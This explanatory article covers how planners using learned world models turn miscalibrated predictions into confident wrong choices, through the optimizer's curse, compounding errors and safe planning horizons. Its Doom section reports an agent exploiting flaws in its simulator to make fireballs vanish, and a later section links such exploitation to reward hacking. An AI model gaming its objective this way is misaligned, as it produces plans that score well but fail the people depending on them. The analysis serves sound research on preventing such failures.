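# How AI planning turns errors in a world model into confident wrong decisions

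## What is planning on a world model, and what makes the model miscalibrated?

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by first predicting what each option would lead to. These predictions come from a world model, which takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts what happens next. The planner compares the predicted results and chooses an action. Because it relies only on these predictions, it can confidently choose a bad action if the model wrongly predicts a good result and doesn't indicate any uncertainty.

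Control engineers have long written such models by hand from the laws of physics, while a learned world model is trained on recorded experience. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller was paired with a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber brought the idea into deep learning and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by its own network. The term has since spread to video generators and language models, and its meaning has loosened. In reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, it still refers narrowly to a learned rule for how the situation changes, plus a predictor of reward.

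### The basic terms

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a building. It can use a corridor, which always takes 20 minutes, or a ramp, which takes 10 minutes if the robot keeps its grip and 60 if it slips.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot stands and whether the ramp is wet. An *action* is one of the things the robot can do in that state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state after each action. The important one for the ramp is the slip rate. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here the time spent, counted as a loss. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *value* of a state is the expected total reward from there on under a given policy. Value can differ a good deal from reward because it includes later steps. The first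 metre of the ramp takes no more time than the first metre of the corridor, but the value of each route also depends on what happens afterwards. A *rollout* is a chain of predictions in which each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, and the *horizon* is the number of steps the plan looks ahead.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, put these pieces together as a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for such problems. In the usual notation it consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′, a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy is π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state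 s, and its value is

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over everything that could happen. With γ = 0.99 the weights in that sum add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the planner behaves roughly as if it looked 100 steps ahead.

The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ],

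with the sum running over all next states s′. In words: try each action, add its immediate reward to the discounted average value of where it leads, and keep the best. Dynamic programming, the classical way to solve this equation, needs perfect knowledge of P and R, as Gammelli and colleagues point out, and for a robot dealing with friction and contact nobody has that. A system with a learned model therefore puts an estimate, P̂, where P should stand. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the common practice as certainty equivalence: the planner optimises as though the estimate were the real environment. The equation has no slot for doubt about P̂. Anyone who wants the planner to take account of such doubt has to add it.

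### Searching with the model and training inside it

Some systems search at the moment of decision for the action sequence a₀, …, a_{H−1} with the highest predicted total reward over a horizon of H steps, starting from the current state s₀. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists the main variants. PlaNet uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few, samples again around those, and repeats. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, searches a tree of possible moves. TD-MPC uses model predictive control, in which the robot carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result, and plans again.

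Replanning corrects many small errors, because each new observation replaces a prediction. It helps less with errors about irreversible steps. Once the robot has slipped on the ramp, a new plan cannot recover the 50 minutes lost.

Other systems, such as Dreamer and IRIS, train a policy inside the model. The policy acts, the model supplies the next state and the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy over many imagined rollouts. The finished policy can then act without using the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that it may still carry the regularities and biases of its imagined training. Repairing the model therefore improves a searching system immediately, but doesn't improve a policy trained on the old version until that policy is retrained.

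World models are also used to test robot policies. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a test that needs no real robot. The policy receives an image and outputs a block of actions, a video model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy continues from those frames. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) turns this kind of test into a simple planner: a policy proposes N trajectories, a video model rolls each one out, and a second model that reads images and text picks the most promising. Both methods depend on how well the video model captures the effects of actions. If the frames look right but would have looked much the same under different actions, they can't help the planner choose between those actions.

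### Kinds of world model in use in 2026

Compact latent models predict a short list of numbers, z, instead of images. An encoder φ compresses the history of observations and actions into z, and the model predicts the next z from the current one and the action. Long searches therefore need little computation, but it is hard to see what information the encoder has discarded. Training can also produce an encoder that returns the same z for every observation, which makes prediction perfect but planning impossible. LeWorldModel, a recent example that Zhu discusses, avoids this collapse by pushing the distribution of its z values towards a Gaussian, a bell curve of equal width in every direction.

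Video models of robots predict what the cameras will show. Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, announced a set of these models in November. One of them, Sim-Bimanual, has 16 billion parameters and predicts future frames directly from 59 robot joint values, according to O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*. People can inspect the output by eye, but a realistic picture can hide a mistake about cause and effect, which Wang and colleagues list as the characteristic risk of this type of model.

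Language models can act as simulators for software agents, which issue commands and read the replies. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on more than 10 million recorded interaction sequences to predict the next reply in seven settings, including a computer terminal, web search and an Android phone. If a script is about to run out of memory, for example, the model has to foresee this and produce the error message. The team scored the predictions against real replies on a scale from 0 to 100. Its larger model averaged 58.71, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25, but scored only 37.82 on web search, where the right answer depends on pages that keep changing. All three language models tested as graders scored the predictions highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual correctness. This is a problem for planning because a planner can't tell from a reply's form that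 its content is wrong.

### When a wrong prediction costs something

Suppose the robot's model puts the slip rate on the ramp at 2%, while the true rate is 30%. With a slip rate q, the ramp takes on average

10(1 − q) + 60q = 10 + 50q minutes.

At a slip rate of 2%, the ramp takes an average of 11 minutes, so the planner chooses it for a predicted saving of 9 minutes over the corridor. At the true rate of 30%, the ramp takes an average of 25 minutes, 5 more than the corridor. The two routes tie when 10 + 50q = 20, at a slip rate of 20%.

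Everything turns on that threshold. Keep the model's estimate at 2% and vary the truth:

| True slip rate | Average time by ramp | Better route | Average loss from taking the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 min | ramp | none |
| 15% | 17.5 min | ramp | none |
| 21% | 20.5 min | corridor | 0.5 min |
| 30% | 25 min | corridor | 5 min |

If the true rate is 15%, the model's estimate is wrong by a factor of more than seven and its forecast of the arrival time is off by 6.5 minutes, but the robot still takes the better route. An estimate of 19% when the true rate is 21% is far more accurate, yet it makes the robot take the worse route. The loss is small in that case because the two routes are nearly equal. A large loss occurs only when the true rate is well past the threshold and the estimate is on the wrong side of it.

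Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plan ranks first or whether a plan counts as feasible. Their test compares two models and returns 1 if any such relation differs and 0 if none does. It detects that a choice has changed but doesn't measure how much worse the new choice is, and they say the indicator needs to be used alongside the realised outcome. They also cite work on "objective mismatch", which found that better single-step predictions from a model don't necessarily improve the performance of a controller that uses it. The ramp shows why. A standard prediction score counts errors wherever they fall, but the planner's result depends on the few that put a prediction on the wrong side of a threshold.

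### Calibration is not accuracy

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Let Y = 1 if the robot slips and Y = 0 if it does not, and let p̂ be the probability of a slip that the model gave beforehand. Calibration requires

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p, for every p.

If the model were calibrated, 2% of the crossings with a 2% forecast would end in a slip. On the ramp, 30% do, a gap of 28 percentage points. A common measure of a model's calibration error is the average of this gap, |P(Y = 1 | p̂) − p̂|, over all forecasts.

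Accuracy, unlike calibration, measures how often or how closely predictions match what happens. One way to measure it is to check whether the outcome a model rates as most likely occurs. By this measure, a model with a slip rate of 2% and one with a slip rate of 30% are equally accurate, because both always predict "no slip" and are right on 70% of crossings. But only the second is calibrated, and the robot takes the corridor only when it plans with that model.

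Calibration alone is not enough either. Suppose the ramp is wet on 30% of days, and the robot always slips when it is wet and never when it is dry. A model that forecasts a 30% chance of slipping every day is perfectly calibrated, but it leads the planner to choose the corridor every day, at 20 minutes a trip. A model that forecasts 5% on dry days and 90% on wet ones is miscalibrated on both, but it leads the planner to choose the ramp on dry days and the corridor on wet ones, for an average of 13 minutes. Calibration only requires forecasts to be right on average across a group, so a calibrated model may not distinguish dry days from wet ones, and its forecasts may be wrong on average for the particular plans that a planner picks.

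A probability can also be right only under conditions that the planner never learns of. For example, 2% may be accurate for a dry ramp, but the planner may receive the number without that condition. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that operating assumptions and limits on uncertainty often lie outside the model.

### Lack of knowledge and plain chance

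Even a perfect model of the ramp would not predict every slip. If 30% of crossings end in a slip for reasons that no measurement captures, the right forecast is 30%. Researchers call this unpredictability in the world itself aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the slip rate is 2% or 30%, and more data could reduce it.

The two can be pulled apart with a short calculation. Say the robot's designers think 2% and 30% equally likely. Their overall probability of a slip is 16%, and the variance of the outcome splits into two terms:

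Var(Y) = E[ q(1 − q) ] + Var(q) = 0.115 + 0.020.

The first term measures chance, averaged over the two candidate rates. The second measures uncertainty about which rate is true, and enough test crossings would bring it close to zero. A model that outputs only 16% doesn't show this split. The same figure could come from thousands of crossings, 16% of which ended in a slip, or from giving equal weight to two candidate rates that average 16%.

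Whether an outcome counts as chance depends on what the model's state includes. If a ramp is slippery only when wet, a model with no information about moisture can only represent a robot's slips as random. Adding a moisture sensor to the robot, and its reading to the state, removes that randomness.

Acknowledging the uncertainty does not by itself change the decision. At 16% the ramp takes 18 minutes on average, so a planner that minimises average time still chooses it, even though the designers' own estimate implies that this choice is wrong half the time. Epistemic uncertainty can change the decision when the robot can test the ramp before relying on it, or when its designers want the planner to give bad cases more weight than good ones. Both require a model that can estimate its own epistemic uncertainty, which is a separate problem from predicting slips.

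### Where the errors come from

Four sources of error can each leave the robot with a figure far below the true 30%.

- **Too little data:** with a true slip rate of 30%, five crossings in a row still go smoothly about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and a model that learned from those five would put the risk near zero.
- **Biased data:** if the staff sent the robot over the ramp only on dry days, the record is correct about dry days and misleading about the rest.
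- **A changed world:** the ramp may have had a rough coating when the robot collected its data, and the coating has since worn smooth.
- **A model that cannot represent the truth:** if the model allows a single slip rate for all weather, no setting of that number fits both the wet ramp and the dry one, a situation that statisticians call misspecification.

A slip on the ramp does not show which of these caused it. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a collision or a poor score cannot by itself establish which part of the system failed first, and that sometimes the world model was adequate and the fault lay in the costs the planner used or in how the robot carried out the plan.

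## Why does the best-looking plan tend to be overrated?

A world model can be right on average about a set of plans and still overestimate the one the planner picks. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model happens to overestimate it, and the model's estimate doesn't show which. The top-ranked plan therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

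### How selection inflates an estimate

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among n routes, all of which really take 20 minutes on average. The model's estimate for route i is

V̂ᵢ = V + εᵢ,

where V is the true value (here, minus the travel time) and εᵢ is an error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. The planner takes the route with the highest V̂ᵢ. Since V is the same for all of them, that is simply the route with the largest error in its favour. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the size of the overestimate depends only on σ and on the number of routes:

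| Routes compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Predicted time if σ is 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 min |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 17.5 min |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15.4 min |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 12.5 min |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 10.3 min |

The robot needs 20 minutes in every row. Searching more routes only makes the forecast worse, though the effect grows slowly. A million routes would bring the overestimate to about 4.9σ.

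The routes don't have to be equally good for this to happen. For any set of unbiased estimates,

E[V̂ of the winner] = E[max V̂ᵢ] ≥ max E[V̂ᵢ] = max Vᵢ ≥ E[V of the winner].

The first inequality holds because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The second holds because no choice can be better than the best plan. Real differences between plans shrink the gap, since a plan that is clearly the best will usually be chosen on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected results for three options whose true values are Δ apart, with σ = 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when it is 1, and 0.21 when it is 2. Their 2006 paper gave the last two as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, so disappointment falls much more slowly as Δ grows than they first reported. At Δ = 1, the procedure picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected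 disappointment is still about half a standard deviation.

Correlation between the errors also weakens the effect. In a real planner, one network scores all the plans, and two plans that differ only in their last step share most of their errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the overestimate for 1,000 plans falls from 3.24σ to about 1.0σ.

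### Disappointment and bad decisions

The robot in this example loses nothing by following the top-ranked route, because the others take just as long. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the choice may still be sensible. His example is a decision tree, in which an analyst picks the option with the higher estimate on each branch and then averages over the branches. With two equally good options per branch and σ = 1, each pick inflates the estimate by 0.56 on average. Averaging over more branches doesn't remove this bias, because it is upward on all of them. The Bellman equation also alternates between taking a maximum and taking an average, so a planner that solves it with noisy estimates tends to overstate the value of the whole problem.

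Decisions suffer when the model estimates some plans much more accurately than others. Suppose the corridor takes 20 minutes and the model estimates this exactly. There are also 100 little-used routes that each take 25 minutes, and the model's estimates for these have a σ of 4 minutes. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 25 − 2.51 × 4 = 15 minutes. The planner chooses that route over the corridor for a predicted saving of 5 minutes, but the trip takes 5 minutes longer. The planner would make this mistake about 11% of the time with one little-used route, and almost every time with 100.

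### Shrinking the estimates

The usual remedy is to treat an unusually good estimate as partly luck. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends starting from a prior distribution, which describes how good plans of this kind generally are. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate, and the planner chooses by the results instead of the raw estimates. If the true values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the corrected estimate is

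E[V | V̂] = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V̂ − μ).

The estimate moves further back toward μ as σ grows relative to τ, from barely at all when σ is small to most of the way when it is large. The correction still holds after selection because the planner chooses using only the estimates, which the formula already takes into account.

If σ is the same for every plan, shrinking the estimates corrects the forecasts without changing the ranking. If σ varies, shrinking can change which plan is chosen. With μ = 0 and τ = 1, a plan with an estimate of 3 and a σ of 3 shrinks to 0.3. A plan with an estimate of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so it now ranks first.

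Shrinking the estimates corrects the forecast only if σ is right. Suppose τ and σ are both 1, so the correct shrinkage factor is 0.5, and the planner chooses among 100 plans. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's estimate is on average 3.55 above μ, while its true value is only 1.77 above. If the model's σ were 0.3 instead, the shrinkage factor would be 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92 and the forecast would be 3.25 above μ, which removes only about a sixth of the overestimate.

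Learning the prior from the estimates makes this worse. Gelman, Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one that Gelman published with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007 both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which infers the spread of true values from the spread of the estimates. In the example, the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ² = 2. An analyst who believes that σ is 0.3 attributes 2 − 0.09 = 1.91 of this to real differences between the plans. The shrinkage factor then rises to 0.955, which leaves hardly any correction.

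A model's error bars may also be too narrow for some plans and about right for others. Shrinking the estimates then favours the plans whose error bars are too narrow, so the planner selects for overconfidence as well as error.

### The Doom agent

The calculations so far treat a model's errors as random draws. In a learned model, the errors are fixed properties of a network, and an optimiser can find and use them. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, saw this happen with an agent that learned to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters on the far side of a room in a scenario from the video game Doom. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

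Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which an agent acted at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small controller so that it survived as long as possible inside the second network's predictions. The controller never played the real game during this training.

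In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why such tricks were easy to find. The controller received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Policies that exploit the model's errors also tend to lead to situations far from the training data, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

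Their remedy was to make the simulation more random. The network predicted a mixture of possible next states, for example one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't, and a setting called the temperature controlled how widely the simulation sampled from them. At higher temperatures, fireballs moved less predictably and the agent sometimes died for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

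| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

The two controllers with near-perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random actions. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulation never produced the outcome in which a monster fires, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy therefore looked perfect without any clever trick, and training had no basis for preferring one over another. At 1.0, the model still overstated the score by 277 steps. At 1.15, it understated the score by 174 steps, and the controller did best in the real game. At 1.30, the simulated and real scores nearly agreed, but the simulation had become so hard that the controller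 learned less.

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, also reports that the added randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by playing the real game, which training inside a model is supposed to avoid. The score of 1,092 is also the highest of five, so it may itself be inflated by the optimizer's curse. Its standard error over 100 games is about 56, so its lead of 224 steps over the score at temperature 1.0 is unlikely to be due to luck in those games. A second training run at each temperature could still have produced a different ranking.

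### A theorem about reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a better model could rule out such failures altogether. Let J_P(π) be the value of policy π, averaged over starting states, when the transition probabilities are P, and let P̂ be the model's version of P. The paper calls the two exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

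J_P(π) > J_P(π′) and J_P̂(π′) > J_P̂(π).

In other words, π is in fact better than π′, but the model ranks π′ higher. Errors in the model make it exploitable only if they reverse the order. With a single ramp, a model that puts the slip rate at 2% is exploitable if the true rate is 30%, but not if it is 15%, because at 15% the ramp is still the better route.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can all be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. In any such set, at least one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality, unless the two rankings are identical or all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

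The proof uses gradients, which show how small changes to a policy affect its value. If the gradients under the model and under reality point in different directions at some policy, some small change raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. A step in that direction and a step the opposite way then give two policies whose ranking under the model is the reverse of their true ranking. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, the agreement extends to all policies, and the model ranks every one correctly. It extends because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere.

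With a second ramp, one wrong slip rate is enough to make the model prefer the worse policy. Suppose the robot passes two ramps in turn, each with a 20-minute corridor as the alternative. The true slip rates are 15% and 10%, so the ramps save 2.5 and 5 minutes on average. The model has the correct rate for the second ramp but puts the first at 2%, so it predicts savings of 9 and 5 minutes. It therefore ranks a policy that uses only the first ramp 4 minutes ahead of one that uses only the second, although the second policy is actually 2.5 minutes faster on average.

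Yet a planner that is free to choose any policy would use both ramps, which is also the best policy in reality, even though it would forecast a saving of 14 minutes instead of the actual 7.5. The robot would lose time because of the reversal only if something, such as a weak battery, prevented it from using both ramps.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that the reversal is large or that a planner will choose the worse policy. The paper extends the result to the set of policies whose value lies within ε of the best, so excluding poor policies doesn't rule out reversals. But two policies in that set can't differ by more than ε in true value, so choosing the worse one loses at most ε.

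The paper's numerical example has three states and values of at most 10. Along a one-parameter range of policies, the largest reversal was 0.66 for one wrong model and 4.35 for another. The first model was further from the truth, at a distance of 0.81 compared with 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third wrong model, at a distance of 0.14, reversed no pair in that range. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety, and another theorem limits how large reversals can be when the horizon is short enough. The main theorem does not cover finite lists of policies, and no general condition is known for deciding which of those lists are safe.

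### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent does well on the reward its designers wrote down and badly on what they wanted. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a reversal in how two reward functions rank policies, and their main impossibility result is a special case of the 2026 theorem. One can restate every instance of model exploitation as reward hacking by keeping the true transitions and constructing a false reward that favours whatever the worse policy does more often, but the reverse is not always possible. Suppose the true reward is for pressing a left button and the false one is for pressing a right button. The two rewards rank "always left" and "always right" in opposite order, but no error about transitions could have caused this, because neither reward depends on where an action leads.

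When people judge a planner's imagined behaviour, it matters whether they judge task success or physical realism. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which one imagined path reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7 steps along open squares. Someone judging task success may prefer the shorter path and so reinforce the model's error, whereas someone judging realism would reject it. The researchers retrained maze models on judgements of realism supplied by a program with access to the true maze. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. These figures measure the model's accuracy, not how much better a planner would do with it. *RENEW* also argues that exploitation of model errors, though essentially unavoidable in theory, is concentrated in practice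 where epistemic uncertainty is high. If so, accurate estimates of that uncertainty would show where most of the exploitable errors are.

### What planners do in practice

Two studies from 2026 compared planners' predictions with what they achieved, and neither found a collapse like that of the Doom agent. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) built a planner that takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase the predicted return. Such a method might be especially good at finding a model's errors, so they tested for this on Acrobot Swingup, in which a controller has to swing up a two-link pendulum. Over 30 episodes, the differences between predicted and actual returns were small. This version of the planner had no uncertainty penalty that could explain the result. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning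 kept the differences small.

That evidence comes from one task, and the paper's other results are more mixed. In some environments, a longer planning horizon or more rounds of optimisation lowered performance, possibly because the model was inaccurate. On Dog Run, a difficult task with a simulated four-legged body, the planning system TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training and underestimated them by the end. Selection alone would produce only overestimates, so something else must have caused the underestimates.

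Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared four planners on two navigation tasks in which a simulated robot collects goals while avoiding hazards. Two planners sampled many action sequences, one improved a single plan using gradients, and one combined the two approaches. All four overestimated their returns by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. These errors are large, given that the best planner averaged a return of only 1.30 per episode on the easier task. Each horizon had its own model, so the larger overestimates at 30 steps may not be due to the horizon itself.

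Younger attributes the optimism to the value estimate, which was deliberately trained to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. This kind of error raises the forecasts of all plans and has little effect on their ranking. Younger found no evidence that the combined planner exploited the model more than the sampling planners did, though the purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic of the four at horizons of 20 and 30 steps. Search could still have added to the optimism, because all four planners maximised the same predicted score and may have inflated it equally. Testing this would require a baseline of plans chosen without search.

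Younger also increased the number of sequences the sampling planners tried from 512 to 65,536 per round. If errors were independent, this would raise the winner's overestimate only from about 3.0σ to 4.3σ, and the errors of similar plans are far from independent. The results are consistent with a weak effect. On the easier task, the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 23% to 24% for one planner and from 18% to 26% for the other. With 120 episodes in each condition, even the larger increase could be chance. On the harder task, the extra sequences improved returns and barely changed the violation rate.

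Short horizons and replanning can explain much of the contrast with Doom. The Doom controller trained on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps, with no real observations to correct them, in a model trained only on random play. On Acrobot, Spieler and Behnke's planner looked 15 steps ahead, adjusted five candidates once each, and used a model trained on the agent's own experience. Such a search is unlikely to reach situations missing from the model's training data. The planner also replans after every action. In Doom, if a plan relied on a fireball disappearing, the next observation would show that the fireball was still there, and a replanning agent could move. Replanning therefore often earns more reward than following the original plan would, which narrows the gap between prediction and result without making the model more accurate.

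In Younger's experiments a single violation ended the episode, so replanning could not make up for it. In the main comparison, 21% to 25% of episodes ended in a violation for the combined planner and the two sampling planners with the larger budget. But 93% to 98% of each planner's violations came shortly after a plan that the model had marked as breaking the safety limit. In these cases the planner had no safer fallback and acted anyway.

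## How do small prediction errors grow over a long plan?

If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a 100-step rollout contains one mistake on average. The predictions built on that mistake describe a situation the robot is not in. Longer plans give errors more chances to occur, and an early error spoils more of the plan than a late one.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on this growth is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares a policy's value in the real environment with its value in the model. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them right, so that only its transition probabilities are wrong. The total variation distance measures how wrong they are:

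½ Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ δ for every s and a,

with the sum running over all next states s′. In words, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next states. For the ramp, with a true slip rate of 30% and an estimate of 2%, the distance is 0.28.

Write P and P̂ for the transitions under a fixed policy. Its two values satisfy V = R + γPV and V̂ = R + γP̂V̂, and subtracting one from the other gives

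V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂).

The term with P − P̂ is the error that the model makes at this step. No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share δ of the probability changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The remaining term is the error at the next state, discounted once. If Δ is the largest gap at any state, then

Δ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

The error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), because a longer horizon increases both the number of steps at which the model can go wrong and the amount of reward each mistake can affect. For plans of H steps without discounting, *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an upper bound of δH(H − 1)/2, since a mistake at step t can affect all H − t rewards that follow.

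For long horizons, this bound becomes useless. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.999 it allows an error of 9,990, although no policy can collect more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to the recursion, which lets the model misplace a further share δ at every step until it has misplaced more probability than exists. They track what the two distributions still have in common instead. After t steps, the real and predicted distributions over states overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t. At most 1 − (1 − δ)^t is in the wrong place, and it costs at most that much reward at step t. Adding up the steps gives

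Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − δ)^t] = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

With δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

A simple case reaches the tight bound. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps working, but at each step it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good, which the model leaves out. With γ = 0.99, the model forecasts 100 points and the robot collects 50.3 on average. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance that the task ends at each step, and the breakdowns roughly double that chance. Lobel and Parr use the reverse case, in which the model predicts a trap that doesn't exist, to prove that no smaller bound can hold.

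A planner can lose up to twice the bound, because it may undervalue the best policy and also overvalue the one it picks. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a per-step error of δ = 0.01, it could lose 99.5 points out of a possible 100, so even a model that is 99% right at every step leaves almost no guarantee on the plan's performance.

Permanent breakdowns are the worst case, however. If the values of any two states differ by at most D, the same derivation gives a bound of γδD/(1 − γ), which grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. Suppose the robot loses 5 points in each mishap but then continues as before. At γ = 0.99 and the same 1% chance per step, the forecast would be wrong by about 5 points instead of 50.

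### Errors in position

Total variation distance is a poor measure for physical motion. A model that predicts a gripper's position with certainty but is one millimetre off assigns zero probability to the gripper's actual position. δ is then 1, and the lemma allows almost any error. For physical systems, researchers instead bound the distance between the predicted and actual states.

Let d be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply an existing difference between two states. After H steps, the distance is at most

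d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = d(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same exponential growth rate, with each step multiplying the existing error by up to L. If the model also adds up to 1 mm of new error per step, the prediction never drifts more than 10 mm from reality at L = 0.9. After 50 steps, it can be 50 mm off at L = 1 and almost 1.2 metres off at L = 1.1. Small errors in a ball's predicted position shrink when the ball is settling into a bowl and grow when it is on a ridge, so the same model can be reliable in the bowl and useless on the ridge.

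*On Training in Imagination* (2026) converts this kind of bound into one on value. Once the model and reality have drifted apart, a policy that reacts to the state will act differently in each, so the policy's sensitivity, L_π, matters as well as the environment's, L_f. The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_f = 1, L_π would have to stay below about 0.01, so the policy could hardly react to anything. The condition is this strict because the proof assumes that every reaction makes the drift worse. A policy that steers back towards its path reduces the drift, so real errors can stay small even when the condition fails.

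### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to set a limit on the horizon. Since a wrong model almost always reverses the order of some policies, the paper asks only that no reversal exceed a tolerance ε. A reversal counts if one policy is better by more than ε in reality while the other is better by more than ε in the model. The value errors for the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the tight bound is no larger than ε, this can't happen. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for 1/(1 − γ) gives the safe horizon:

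H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

For ε = 1, the maximum reward for a single step, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, which is 11 steps at δ = 0.01 and 101 at δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

Longer plans require so much more accuracy partly because the tolerance stays fixed at one point while the total reward grows. One point is 9% of the highest possible value at 11 steps but only 1% at 101. If the tolerance is always 10% of the highest possible value, the same bound gives a safe horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ). That is 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001, so making the model ten times as accurate extends the safe horizon nearly tenfold.

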